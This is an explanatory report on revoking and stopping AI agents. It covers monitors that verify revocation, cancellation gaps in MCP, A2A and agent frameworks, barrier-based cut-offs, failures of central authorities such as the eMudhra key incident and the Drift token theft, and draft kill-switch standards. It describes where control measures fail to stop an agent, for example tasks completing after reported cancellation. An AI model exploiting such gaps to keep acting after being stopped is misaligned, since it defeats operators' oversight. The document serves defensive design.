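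Saving the evidence takes most of the monitor's time. With 1,024 gateways, saving all the receipts took 3.8 seconds. With eight gateways and 10,000 calls, saving the records of the calls' effects took 10.2 seconds. In both cases, reaching a verdict usually took no more than about 25 milliseconds.

Two other experiments missed targets the researchers had set in advance. The first simulated ten revocation methods across 1,000 gateways. One method combined pushed notices with a separate repair route that let gateways get missed notices from one another or from a readable log.

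| Gateways cut off from direct notices | Method | Calls allowed after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Polling a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.66 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Polling a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

The researchers chose a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway, so push with repair failed at 50%, while polling passed at both levels. A company that could handle 9.5 messages per gateway might gladly accept them to prevent about 49 unauthorized calls per gateway. The targets also required explicit evidence that each gateway had applied the revocation. Expiry and heartbeats failed that requirement, even though they are designed to end access without such evidence.

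The second experiment tested whether allocating effort according to risk would work at least 30% better than spreading it evenly. Across 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, the risk-based approach did slightly worse on both measures. The difference in the main measure of harm was 0.09 (95% interval −0.28 to 0.53), so either approach could be better.

### Work that no longer needs the credential

An observation period can end too soon. Suppose an agent schedules a payment for the next morning, and the operator then revokes its token and watches for an hour. No payment occurs, every gateway returns a receipt, and the monitor reports that the revocation is complete. The payment may still go through the next morning if the payment service checked the agent's permission when it accepted the job and doesn't check it again.

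Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with their worker shared by two parties, here called A and B. Under A's authority, the worker makes a reservation with a provider and places a message in a queue. The operator then takes three steps.

1. The operator asks to cancel the task and receives an acknowledgement.
2. The operator revokes the token that started the task.
3. The operator sees that the local process has exited.

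The queue accepted the message before any of this happened, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a final action, such as a hotel booking. Each of the three reports was true but described only part of the system.

| Report | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | The underlying job and its subtasks |
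| Process exited | One program has ended | Queued messages, timers and remote tasks |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer considers that token valid | Derived tokens, cached permissions and accepted jobs |

Shutting down the shared worker would also end B's work, so the operator needs to stop A's work at the services that can complete it.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension for long jobs lets a tool server immediately return a task identifier that the client can use to check progress. Under its rules, the server must acknowledge a valid cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still finish, and its status may never change to "cancelled".

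*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the November 2025 version of MCP Tasks answered a cancellation request with the task's state, while the July 2026 version returns only an acknowledgement. The newer version also removed the method for listing tasks. The client may delete its own record of a task as soon as it requests cancellation, but an operator who wants evidence that the task has stopped should keep its identifier and continue checking its state.

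The A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, which lets one agent delegate work to another, requires the remote agent only to try to cancel a task when asked. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that the calling agent can see the task's identifier and state but not the remote agent's tools or plan. It therefore can't see for itself whether a cancelled task left a message in a queue. According to *Airlock* (2026), the protocol also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator must list them and cancel each one.

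A system can record a task as cancelled even though the task ran to completion. In a test for *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different machines, each task consisted of 12 writes, and the researchers requested cancellation after the third. The system recorded every task as cancelled, but only the programs that checked for cancellation before every write stopped at that point. The others completed all 12 writes, including eight or nine after the cancellation response.

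The software that runs agents on a single machine has similar gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks with small programs that used no language model. In all six, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Tools running on a separate thread kept going in all five Python frameworks. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but kept going in the JavaScript framework.

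The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. With three of them, an action could take effect after the caller had received a timeout error. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action went through. OpenAI's Agents SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which at least warned the developer. The tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often, and each cancellation or timeout failure involved only an action already in progress.

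Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve every action before the action takes effect. Once a run is cancelled, the gate blocks any further actions from it. The gate prevented every failure in the tests and added about one millisecond per write, but it can't stop an action that reaches a tool by another route.

### A cut-off, barriers and messages in transit

Zhu and Wang extend this idea to work spread over several services. The procedure has four main steps.

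1. The issuer permanently retires the authority behind A's work and stops granting permissions under it. In the same step, it fixes a list of the services to check and the messages already sent under that authority.
2. Each service installs a barrier at the point where an action becomes final. From then on, it refuses any action that relies on the retired authority. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before the barrier.
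3. The system matches every message on the list to one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.
4. A verifier checks the services' signed reports and decides whether A's work has stopped.

The worker can still switch a task to B's authority after a new check, as described earlier.

The cut-off prevents new permissions, but a service can still accept work authorized earlier until it installs its barrier. In the hotel example, the hotel's booking system would need a barrier at the point where it turns a reservation into a booking. If the agent's message arrived after the barrier was in place, the system would refuse it, even though A's authority had been valid when the agent sent it. If the booking came first, the hotel would record it with a receipt. Each service uses its own log to tell whether the action or the barrier came first, so the services don't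 need synchronized clocks.

The third step detects work moving between services. Suppose one service sends a message and then reports that it has no work left. The receiving service reports the same just before the message arrives. Both reports are accurate, but the message can still start a job. Each message has its own identifier because the totals sent and received could still match if one message were lost and another duplicated.

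The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed service has a barrier, and the reports account for all relevant work and messages |
| Not stopped | The verifier knows of active work, an unresolved message or an action accepted after a barrier |
| Unknown | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nothing proves that work continues |

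If one service reports active work and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not stopped", because the known work is enough to establish that. A timeout never changes "unknown" to "stopped". Zhu and Wang's term for "stopped" is "quiescent", which means only that the retired authority can't cause any new protected action at the listed services. Processes may still be running for other parties, and bookings or payments accepted before the barriers remain until someone reverses them.

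This verdict covers the payment scheduled for the next morning, which someone watching for an hour would miss. Either the payment service has a barrier that will block the payment, or it has a record that it accepted the payment earlier and issued a receipt. In the second case, the operator knows to reverse the payment separately.

### A small test, and services that do not cooperate

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases on a local system. A real worker process tried to carry out actions after cancellation, but the actions only wrote harmless records and involved no outside service. In the main comparison, they gave the worker the same kind of scheduled action under three sets of controls.

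| Controls | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut-off | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut-off and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

The barrier was therefore what stopped the action. It also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its records before the cut-off. Two cases with missing evidence correctly produced "unknown". A separate checking program confirmed all 17 outcomes. It also rejected 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes.

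With so few cases, all of them designed by the researchers, the tests can confirm that the software follows its rules but say little about how it would perform with real providers. The guarantee for larger systems comes from a mathematical proof, which depends on every listed service meeting several conditions:

- It must find every task, token, timer, queued message and reservation that relies on the retired authority.
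- Every protected action must pass through its barrier, with no other route to the tool.
- The barrier and the records must survive crashes and restarts.
- It must track each message it exchanges with other services.

The list of services must also be complete, because the verifier can't account for one that it doesn't know about.

If a service offers neither a barrier nor a full list of its pending work, the operator cannot reach a positive verdict, because the service would look the same whether or not it had a delayed job waiting. Liu and colleagues make the same kind of argument about stored notices. A service that stays offline permanently also prevents a positive verdict, so a single service of either kind can leave the whole verdict at "unknown" indefinitely.

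In Deochake's example, the company runs its own repositories, build pipelines and deployment targets, so it could add barriers to all of them. It should start with the deployment targets, where a late action would do the most harm. If a sub-agent had also ordered work from an outside provider that offered only cooperative cancellation, the company could not confirm that this work had stopped. It could still limit the damage, for example by making its own systems refuse anything the provider sent back.

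Even full cooperation is not enough to confirm that a revocation has taken effect if an attacker controls a barrier, the issuer's record or the verifier's signing key. Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that all of these remain trustworthy.

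## How a central authority fails

A central authority can become unreachable, lose control of its signing key or give a wrong order. Browsers and cloud services ran into these problems long before anyone issued credentials to AI agents.

### Apple's silent status server

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, apps on Macs around the world took minutes to open or didn't open at all. A macOS program called trustd uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with Apple whether an app developer's certificate is still valid. According to Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple's CDN* (2020), demand for Big Sur overloaded Apple's content delivery network, and the OCSP servers stopped responding.

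Apple had designed the check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection skipped it and opened the app. But if the Mac could reach the server and got no reply, trustd kept waiting. In *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (Tsai, 2020), one developer reports that apps hung only when the Mac was connected to Wi-Fi. Another, Jeff Johnson, fixed the problem by blocking the connection to Apple's server. The query then failed instead of going unanswered, and the Mac ignored the failure. Anyone who left the block in place would also have stopped learning of revocations.

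A verifier therefore needs a time limit for each status query and a rule for what to do when the limit passes. Even with a limit, delays can add up. If a code repository waits 30 seconds on each call for an authorization server that never replies, an agent making 100 calls one after another loses 50 minutes. The repository could avoid most of this delay by recording that the server is down and querying it again only once a minute.

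The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020) says the outage lasted about an hour, while The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) says the server was down for several hours. Four days after the outage, Apple said it had stopped logging the internet addresses of Macs making certificate checks. It also promised that within a year it would introduce an encrypted protocol, stronger protection against server failure and a setting to turn the checks off. By August 2021, The Eclectic Light Company had found no sign of the encrypted protocol or the setting, though there appeared to have been no more outages. Encryption complicates the checks because an encrypted connection normally relies on a certificate whose status the Mac would also have to check.

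### Google Cloud's blank policy fields

Google Cloud failed closed on 12 June 2025. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the databases behind Service Control, which checks requests to Google's services against policies and usage quotas. The change spread around the world within seconds, according to the part of Google's report quoted by Willison (2025). Service Control couldn't handle the blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had introduced the faulty code one region at a time to limit the effect of any mistake, but during that rollout no region received a policy that would trigger the fault.

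According to Google's first analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, requests from outside were rejected until engineers bypassed the quota check. Most regions recovered within two hours, but recovery took much longer in one US region, where the policy database became overloaded. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records problems that started about five minutes after the policy change and lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes. The problems affected everyone who used GitLab's machines to build and test code, the kind of service that the sub-agents in Deochake's example rely on.

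Google's public status page was also down, so the first incident report appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers had no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud, according to the copy of Google's report published by Ventrata, a customer.

Google plans to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests still go through if a check breaks. Failing open is reasonable for quotas, since the main risk is that some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it would be a poor rule for revocation. A company building a similar system should therefore keep the two checks separate and decide for each whether it fails open or closed.

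BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that Google's Identity and Access Management service, which controls who may use which resources, was among the affected products. Resources already running were not directly affected. This is dangerous for revocation because an agent on a rented machine could keep working while its operator could not change its permissions. The operator needs another way to stop the agent, such as a gateway hosted elsewhere. Short credential lifetimes also help.

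Revocations need to reach every verifier within seconds, so an operator can't roll them out region by region, as it would new code. A malformed revocation list could therefore crash every verifier at once. To prevent this, each verifier should test a new list before loading it, and keep using the old one for a limited time if the test fails.

### Eight signing keys that anyone could guess

On 17 October 2026, a researcher told browser makers that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were easy to work out. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness. Anyone could have used them to create a certificate for any website.

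In April 2025, the Indian tech company eMudhra created keys that should each have been a random 384-bit number. One was the number four, and others were 56 and 115, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. eMudhra blamed a flaw in one step of its formal procedure for creating keys. The mistake went unnoticed for 18 months, through two independent audits. The company's chairman said it had led to no compromises or data breaches.

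| Party | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Blocked the certificates in Firefox through OneCRL | 17 October, 2 hours 53 minutes after receiving the report |
| Google | Blocked the keys in Chrome through CRLSets | 17 October |
| eMudhra | Revoked the certificates | Within 14 hours of the discovery, by its own account |
| Apple | Blocked the certificates on its devices | 19 October |
| Microsoft | Blocked the certificates | 20 October |
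| Node.js developers | Preparing an update | Still pending on 20 October |

The dates for Apple, Microsoft and Node.js come from Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website where people can test whether their software still trusts the keys. eMudhra's own revocation protected only software that checks for it. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, a message to other companies that maintain lists of trusted CAs, explained that programs that reliably check revocation and fail closed needed no action. For other programs, the companies had to block the intermediate certificates themselves or consider removing the root certificates above them.

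Much of the software that agents use falls into this second group. macOS's built-in curl uses its own file of trusted CAs and doesn't check revocation, so it still trusted the keys after Apple had blocked them elsewhere in the system. The Go programming language and a widely used Python package of trusted certificates also needed updates. An agent that runs scripts could therefore connect to an impostor website that the browser on the same computer would reject.

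Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that trusted-CA lists are embedded in dozens of products and that most organisations have no inventory of them. The affected certificates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a program that never checks revocation and never gets an update is exposed for more than 13 years.

The problem also went beyond the original eight certificates. In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

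### Why an issuer is harder to revoke than one credential

An issuer revokes a single credential by adding its serial number to a list. This doesn't work against forgeries made with a stolen signing key, because the issuer has no record of them. The only complete remedy is to stop accepting the key, which also invalidates every legitimate credential signed with it.

If the key belongs to an intermediate CA, the CA above it can revoke its certificate. A root CA has no CA above it, and verifiers accept its certificate as a trust anchor, so someone has to remove that certificate from each verifier, usually through a software update.

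Attackers breached DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), in 2011. Browser and operating system makers removed it from their lists of trusted CAs, which made all its certificates untrusted (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*, 2020). The company later went bankrupt.

Access tokens have the same weakness. In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens for email accounts at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a validation flaw led Microsoft's business email service to accept it too. Revoking users' tokens would not have stopped the attackers, because Microsoft had never issued the forged tokens. Microsoft had to make its services reject the stolen key. It ran both the issuer and the email service, so it didn't need to wait for other companies to update their software.

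Even removing a CA's certificate may not be enough if another CA has signed the same key. This practice, called cross-signing, lets a new CA's certificates work before browsers have added its own root. The second certificate contains the same name and public key but has a different issuer. If a browser maker blocks only the first, software can still reach a trusted root through the second.

Hiller and colleagues studied 225 million certificates collected over more than seven years. They found 86 groups of cross-signed root certificates and 236 of cross-signed intermediate certificates. One CA certificate had more than 45 million possible paths to trusted roots. Some of these paths remained valid after browser or operating system makers had withdrawn trust in a CA.

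Cross-signing also complicated the response to the eMudhra keys. The CA Sectigo had cross-signed some of eMudhra's certificates, so removing eMudhra's root alone would have left the certificate paths through a Sectigo root valid. Chrome avoided this by blocking the public keys, which covered every certificate that contained them. The same approach suits a compromised agent whose key several organisations have certified, since blocking the key at every service makes all of those certificates useless.

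### Issuers that are too big to be revoked

Removing an issuer is much harder when many honest customers depend on it. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) cites a study in which three companies had issued about 75% of web certificates. A single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of the certificates valid in March 2013. Revoking that key after a theft would have made about a quarter of encrypted websites unavailable, unless visitors ignored their browser's warnings.

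The paper calls such certificates "too big to be revoked". Browser makers removed DigiNotar but not Comodo, a much larger CA that had also been attacked. The Comodo certificate involved was never revoked and was still on their lists when the paper appeared, by which time Comodo had about a third of the market. Comodo's size made removing it far more disruptive, but may not fully explain the different treatment, because the two attacks also differed in other ways.

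If a large company signs the credentials of its 10,000 agents with one key, its security team may hesitate to revoke that key on weak evidence, because doing so would stop every agent even if the alarm were false. With a separate key for each department, a revocation would stop fewer agents, but the team would have more keys to protect.

### PKISN's cut-off date

PKISN, which Szalachowski and colleagues propose, separates certificates that a CA signed before its key was stolen from those that a thief may have signed afterwards. It requires CAs or website owners to submit every certificate to a public log that records when it arrived, because a thief can write any date in the certificate itself.

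1. When the log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise with a registration time and then adds the certificate to its records.
2. If a CA discovers that its key has been misused, it finds the first illegitimate certificate in the log. It then revokes its own certificate from that moment onward, using a separate revocation key that it keeps offline and can use only once.
3. The browser receives the certificates and a proof from the log, which includes any revocations. It accepts a certificate only if its registration time falls within the period when the CA above it was still trustworthy.

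Let t꜀ be the time at which the log registered a certificate, and let tₚ be the registration time of the CA certificate above it. Let eₚ be the time at which the CA certificate expires or its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. The browser requires

tₚ < t꜀ < eₚ

at every level of the chain. The website's own certificate must also be neither expired nor revoked.

Suppose a thief registers a forged certificate in the log on 10 June and the CA discovers it on 20 June. The CA revokes its own certificate from the moment the forgery entered the log. Browsers then reject the forgery but still accept a website whose certificate entered the log in March. If the thief backdates another certificate to March, browsers reject that one too, because it entered the log after the cut-off. They also reject an honest website's certificate from 15 June, so that website needs a new one, but this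 affects only customers who got certificates in those ten days instead of all the CA's customers.

The remedy depends on finding the first misuse. If the CA overlooks a forgery from 5 June and sets the cut-off at 10 June, the forgery remains valid until someone notices and revokes it. Weak keys like eMudhra's make the first misuse particularly hard to find, because anyone could have used them from the day they were created. Website owners could still search the log for certificates they had not requested, but every certificate from those 18 months would be suspect until its owner had checked it.

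The revoked CA can no longer revoke its surviving certificates, because a thief might otherwise use the stolen key to invalidate them. A CA higher in the chain still can. Szalachowski and colleagues therefore recommend replacing these certificates within days or weeks.

PKISN also creates new dependencies. The basic design has a single log, which must be highly available for reading and adding entries. If it goes down, nobody can register new certificates or revocations. Monitors keep copies of the log and can detect whether the log shows different records to different people, but the PKISN paper acknowledges that this does not completely protect against a malicious log. The browser maker's key can revoke any certificate, and PKISN has no way to revoke that key.

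Chrome now uses a similar cut-off for eMudhra's remaining root certificate because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the problem was limited to the known weak keys. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), certificates with a log timestamp no later than 16 November 2026 would keep working, and newer ones would not.

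PKISN sets its cut-off at the first known misuse, to reject forgeries that already exist. Chrome set its cut-off close to its announcement, which stops new certificates and gives existing customers time to move elsewhere, but would not block a forgery already in the logs. For the keys known to be weak, Chrome blocked everything, whatever the date.

Companies can apply the same idea to agents' tokens without a public log. An authorization server that records every token it issues can recognise forgeries because they are missing from its records. If someone steals its signing key, services could stop relying on signatures and use introspection to check each token with the server until it has replaced the key and the tokens, so honest agents could keep working. This would fail if the thief could also alter the server's records, and the server would need enough capacity for the surge in queries.

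### When the order to revoke is wrong

A justified mass revocation can still harm people who did nothing wrong. If a certificate authority discovers that it checked a batch of applications incorrectly, it may have to revoke every certificate in the batch, including those of legitimate websites. Visitors whose browsers check revocation then can't reach those sites unless the owners install replacement certificates in time.

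For agents, how long the disruption lasts depends on how fast the issuer can create new credentials. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, an issuer built for five-minute credentials could replace every agent's credential in about two and a half minutes, while one built for one-hour credentials would need about half an hour. Short lifetimes therefore speed up recovery from a mass revocation, provided the agents' underlying identities remain valid.

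Revocations can also reach further than intended, as can happen when a revocation cascades through agents with more than one parent. Hiller and colleagues note that the complexity of cross-signing has already led to overly broad revocations.

An attacker could also revoke valid credentials to shut down the services that rely on them. Someone who steals a CA's private key can forge revocations as well as certificates. Szalachowski and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2016, but they pointed out that nothing prevented one.

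PKISN can undo some of this damage. Suppose a thief steals a root CA's key and revokes an honest intermediate CA. Once the root CA sets a cut-off time earlier than that revocation, browsers ignore it, and websites the intermediate CA certified before the cut-off work again. But the root CA can do this only after someone notices the attack. Until then, the false revocation takes effect like any other, so a system that spreads revocations faster also shuts down honest websites sooner.

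A similar attack on a company's agents could stop thousands of them within seconds. Suspending agents, for example with the two-bit status lists described earlier, would make a false alarm easier to reverse than permanently revoking their credentials. But an attacker who controls the issuer could lift a justified suspension just as easily, so the power to restore access needs as much protection as the power to remove it. Requiring several parties to sign an order, which a later section covers, guards against a single stolen key.

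### Companies that hold their customers' tokens

A company that connects to other services on its customers' behalf can become a central point of failure without issuing any credentials. It stores many customers' tokens, so an attacker who breaks into it can reach all their accounts, even if the authorization server that issued the tokens is secure.

Drift, a website chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let it use many businesses' customer records at Salesforce. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to export data from the businesses' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

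On 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. That delay was far longer than the delivery delays discussed earlier. Most of it came before the decision to revoke, which push notices or status lists could not have sped up. Checks on how much data Drift was exporting might have revealed the theft sooner.

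Revocation was relatively simple once the companies acted, because the stolen tokens all belonged to one application. If Drift had held a separate API key for each customer at hundreds of unrelated services, every service would have had to disable its own keys. Drift also had tokens for some other services, and Google separately revoked the ones that let Drift access customers' email.

Revoking the tokens couldn't recover the exported data. The attackers had searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that employees had typed into support cases and other records. Each affected organisation had to find and replace these secrets, since they would keep working after Drift lost access.

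AI agents are likely to increase the number of such intermediaries, because an agent is more useful when it can reach a user's email, calendar, files and customer records. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers may hold tokens for all of these. Storing each customer's tokens under a separate encryption key would limit some thefts, but not a theft by an attacker who controls the software that uses the keys.

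Companies can also create a shared point of failure among their own agents. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an identity system for AI agents, an agent identity has no credential of its own. A "blueprint" holds the credential and uses it to get tokens for the agent identities created from it. This leaves fewer secrets to manage, but someone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to act as any of those agents.

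If the 50 sub-agents in Deochake's example shared a blueprint, the operator could stop a misbehaving agent by disabling its identity. But if someone stole the blueprint's credential, disabling one agent's identity would still let the thief get tokens for the other 49. The operator would have to replace the shared credential and either revoke the tokens already issued with it or wait for them to expire. Until the blueprint had a new credential, none of the 50 agents could get new tokens, including those that were working properly.

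## Who may revoke, and who must act on it

At least six parties may have a reason to stop an agent: the user who gave it access, the organisation that runs it (the operator), its developer, the issuer of its credentials, the services it calls, and a public authority. Each sees only part of what the agent does and can cut off only part of its access.

### What each party knows and controls

Suppose a restaurant hires a purchasing firm whose agent orders food from suppliers. A software company developed the agent, and a CA issued its certificate. The restaurant is the user, the purchasing firm is the operator, and each supplier's ordering system is a service.

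| Party | What it knows | What it can switch off | If it is absent or hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What it asked for, and whether it still wants it | The agent's access to its own accounts | Unwanted access continues until it expires, or a dishonest user disowns a genuine order |
| Operator | The agent's tasks, logs and sub-agents | The running program and its renewals | Other parties must block the agent from outside |
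| Developer | Faults that affect every copy | A model that it hosts, or a faulty version | Faults remain, or one company disables many customers' agents |
| Issuer | Which credentials it created | Those credentials, wherever services check them | Nobody records the revocation, or forged credentials appear |
| Service | The calls that reach it | The agent's access to that service | A revoked agent's orders still go through |
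| Public authority | Complaints and evidence from many parties | Whatever the law lets it order others to disable | Nobody can compel an unwilling operator, or a wrongful order stops honest agents |

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it works on. Revocation should also stop pending automated work and, where the rules require it, lead to the deletion of data. A restaurant can withdraw a purchasing agent's access at each supplier, but only the firm that runs the agent can find orders waiting in its own queues. The user's right to revoke is therefore incomplete unless the operator has a duty to act on it.

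The operator usually knows the most about the agent but may no longer exist. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, give the example of an agent that keeps dealing with a government after the company that deployed it has dissolved. The issuer can then refuse to renew the agent's credentials, and each service can block the agent.

A service can refuse an agent without anyone's permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, advises organisations to decide in advance which unknown agents they will deal with, how much they will risk, and what behaviour will end the relationship. But one service's block does not protect other services, and the agent may return under a new name. Its owner may also have dozens of other identities. On Moltbook, a social network for agents,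 security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

A public authority may have no technical means of stopping an agent, but it can give other parties the legal power to do so. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared registries and marketplaces, and that an operator who triggered a wider halt might have no legal protection against claims for the interruption.

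A workable starting point is to let each party revoke what it granted. The restaurant could stop the agent from ordering on its behalf, while only the purchasing firm could stop it for every customer. This rule doesn't settle who should act when the purchasing firm is the problem. Surapani and colleagues list related questions that remain open between organisations, including who may vouch for an agent's role and whose evidence determines responsibility for harm.

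### A kill switch in the certificate

Three proposals for agent credentials differ on who may revoke a credential and who must act on the revocation. All are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and none has the IETF's endorsement.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds a block of information about the agent to an ordinary certificate. The block names the organisation that owns the agent and the platform that manages it, lists permitted actions, and gives a trust level from 0 to 4. It can also contain the web address of a kill switch.

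1. Someone sends the address a signed request containing the certificate's serial number.
2. The platform must immediately halt all the agent's operations and record who made the request, when and why.
3. The platform should tell the CA, which should update its OCSP answers within 60 seconds of a revocation.
4. Services should query the CA at every interaction, not just when the agent connects.

The draft requires anyone who asks to kill an agent to prove their identity, but doesn't define who has the right to ask. In the restaurant example, it could be the restaurant, the purchasing firm or both. An implementer would have to decide, because if any customer could use the kill switch, one restaurant could stop the agent for all the others. A killed agent can resume only with a new certificate.

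The kill switch also depends on an honest platform. An attacker who controls the platform can ignore the operator's revocation request, so the operator needs a way to ask the CA directly. The attacker could also request certificates with higher trust levels, so Sharif advises CAs to watch for a sudden rise in such requests.

If the kill switch is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. Someone who knocks the kill switch's address offline can therefore stop every agent whose certificate contains that address. The draft recommends hosting the kill switch separately from the agent and keeping it highly available. It doesn't specify how often the platform should test the connection or whether an agent stopped by an outage may resume.

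The draft requires trust level 4 and a person's explicit consent for the most dangerous actions, namely deployments, deletions and large payments. The person can consent through software or with a physical device that signs a receipt. In Deochake's example, a person would have to approve each deployment, so an alert approver could keep the flawed patches out of production even before anyone revoked a credential. The 50 sub-agents could probably keep committing code, though, because level 2 allows updates.

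Version 03, dated 31 July 2026, still gives two different identifiers for the same block of agent information. Software that looks for one wouldn't recognise a block stored under the other. Verifiers aren't required to understand the block, so the software would accept the certificate anyway and ignore the trust level.

### Notices from a governance platform

*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) assigns most of the work to a "governance platform", which keeps a registry of agents, signs their certificates and announces revocations. The design is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for agents' network traffic.

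The draft requires revocation in five cases:

- the registry marks the agent as revoked or deprecated
- the agent's founding record becomes invalid
- the agent's permissions need to change
- the principal requests revocation
- someone detects a breach of trust

The platform then records the revocation in a public log and notifies every component that has an open session with the agent. Each component must end its sessions with the agent before processing another request. The target is to end them all within 30 seconds of the revocation. At two calls a second each, Deochake's 50 sub-agents could make 3,000 calls in that time, compared with 6,000 in the 60 seconds that Sharif allows for a CA's update.

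The revocation notice goes only to components with open sessions. A revoked agent could still connect to a new service, which would have to check the certificate's status by OCSP or a revocation list. When an agent's permissions change, its replacement certificate keeps the same identifier. Components that receive a notice must end every session under that identifier, so a late notice about the old certificate could interrupt sessions that already use the new one.

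The fourth case gives the principal a right to revocation, but the draft uses "principal" for two different parties. One is the owner recorded in the certificate (here, the purchasing firm), and the other is the party for whom the agent makes a particular request (here, the restaurant). If only the owner counts as the principal, the restaurant must withdraw its permission in another way.

The public log would let outsiders see when a platform had issued or revoked a certificate, but Hood does not assume that the log exists yet. Until it does, platforms issue certificates without proof of logging, and services must not base trust decisions on whether a certificate has that proof. The platform itself signs the certificates, keeps the registry and sends the notices, so without the log outsiders have little independent evidence of what it has done.

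### Two proposals called Agent Identity Protocol

The third draft, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), is separate from Prakash's protocol of the same name, which builds delegation chains from Biscuit tokens. Singla's protocol uses decentralised identifiers, a web standard for names that don't depend on a central identity provider. It requires every action by an agent to trace back to a person or an authorised organisation.

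Under this protocol, registries accept and check revocation requests, answer status queries, publish a revocation list, and push notices to subscribers. Agents carry short-lived tokens, and services must check revocation in real time for sensitive operations in the second of three security tiers. Sensitive operations therefore still depend on the agent's registry being online, although an outage would affect fewer agents if they were spread across several registries.

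| | X.509 profile | AGTP certificate | Singla's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 03, 31 July 2026 | 02, 1 June 2026 | 03, 10 June 2026 |
| What triggers revocation | A signed kill-switch request, or a revocation by the CA | Five listed events, including a principal's request | A request that the registry accepts |
| Intended speed | Immediate halt by the platform, CA status within 60 seconds | Sessions end within 30 seconds | Real-time check for sensitive operations |
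| Who runs the servers | The CA and the operator of the kill switch | The governance platform | The registry |

An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its author replaces it. Hood's version 02 reached its expiry date on 3 December 2026, and Singla's version 03 reaches its on 12 December. Liu and colleagues cited the same two versions in October. A company that adopted any of these drafts now should expect the rules to change.

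### No common issuer

A service can act on a revocation only if it recognises the party that announced it. Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that the technical standards for decentralised credentials were mature, but that no widely trusted issuer existed to make agents' credentials meaningful. Companies that run agent platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, so self-hosted agents have no issuer.

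They compare the gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled on the web by issuing free certificates automatically. No organisation has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could do this with government money, but none had done so.

The comparison with Let's Encrypt is useful, but it makes issuing agent credentials look easier than it is. Let's Encrypt only needs to check that an applicant controls a domain name. A credential that helps a service decide whether to trust an agent would also have to show who is responsible for the agent, which is harder to automate. Even Sharif's profile does not require the CA to judge whether an agent should have the permissions it requests.

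*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests using existing web certificates and giving each agent its own certificate and subdomain, which would help others confirm that they were dealing with the right agent. Domain name registrars would then become the central parties. A registrar could prevent an agent from renewing its certificate by suspending its domain, but the current certificate would remain valid until it expired.

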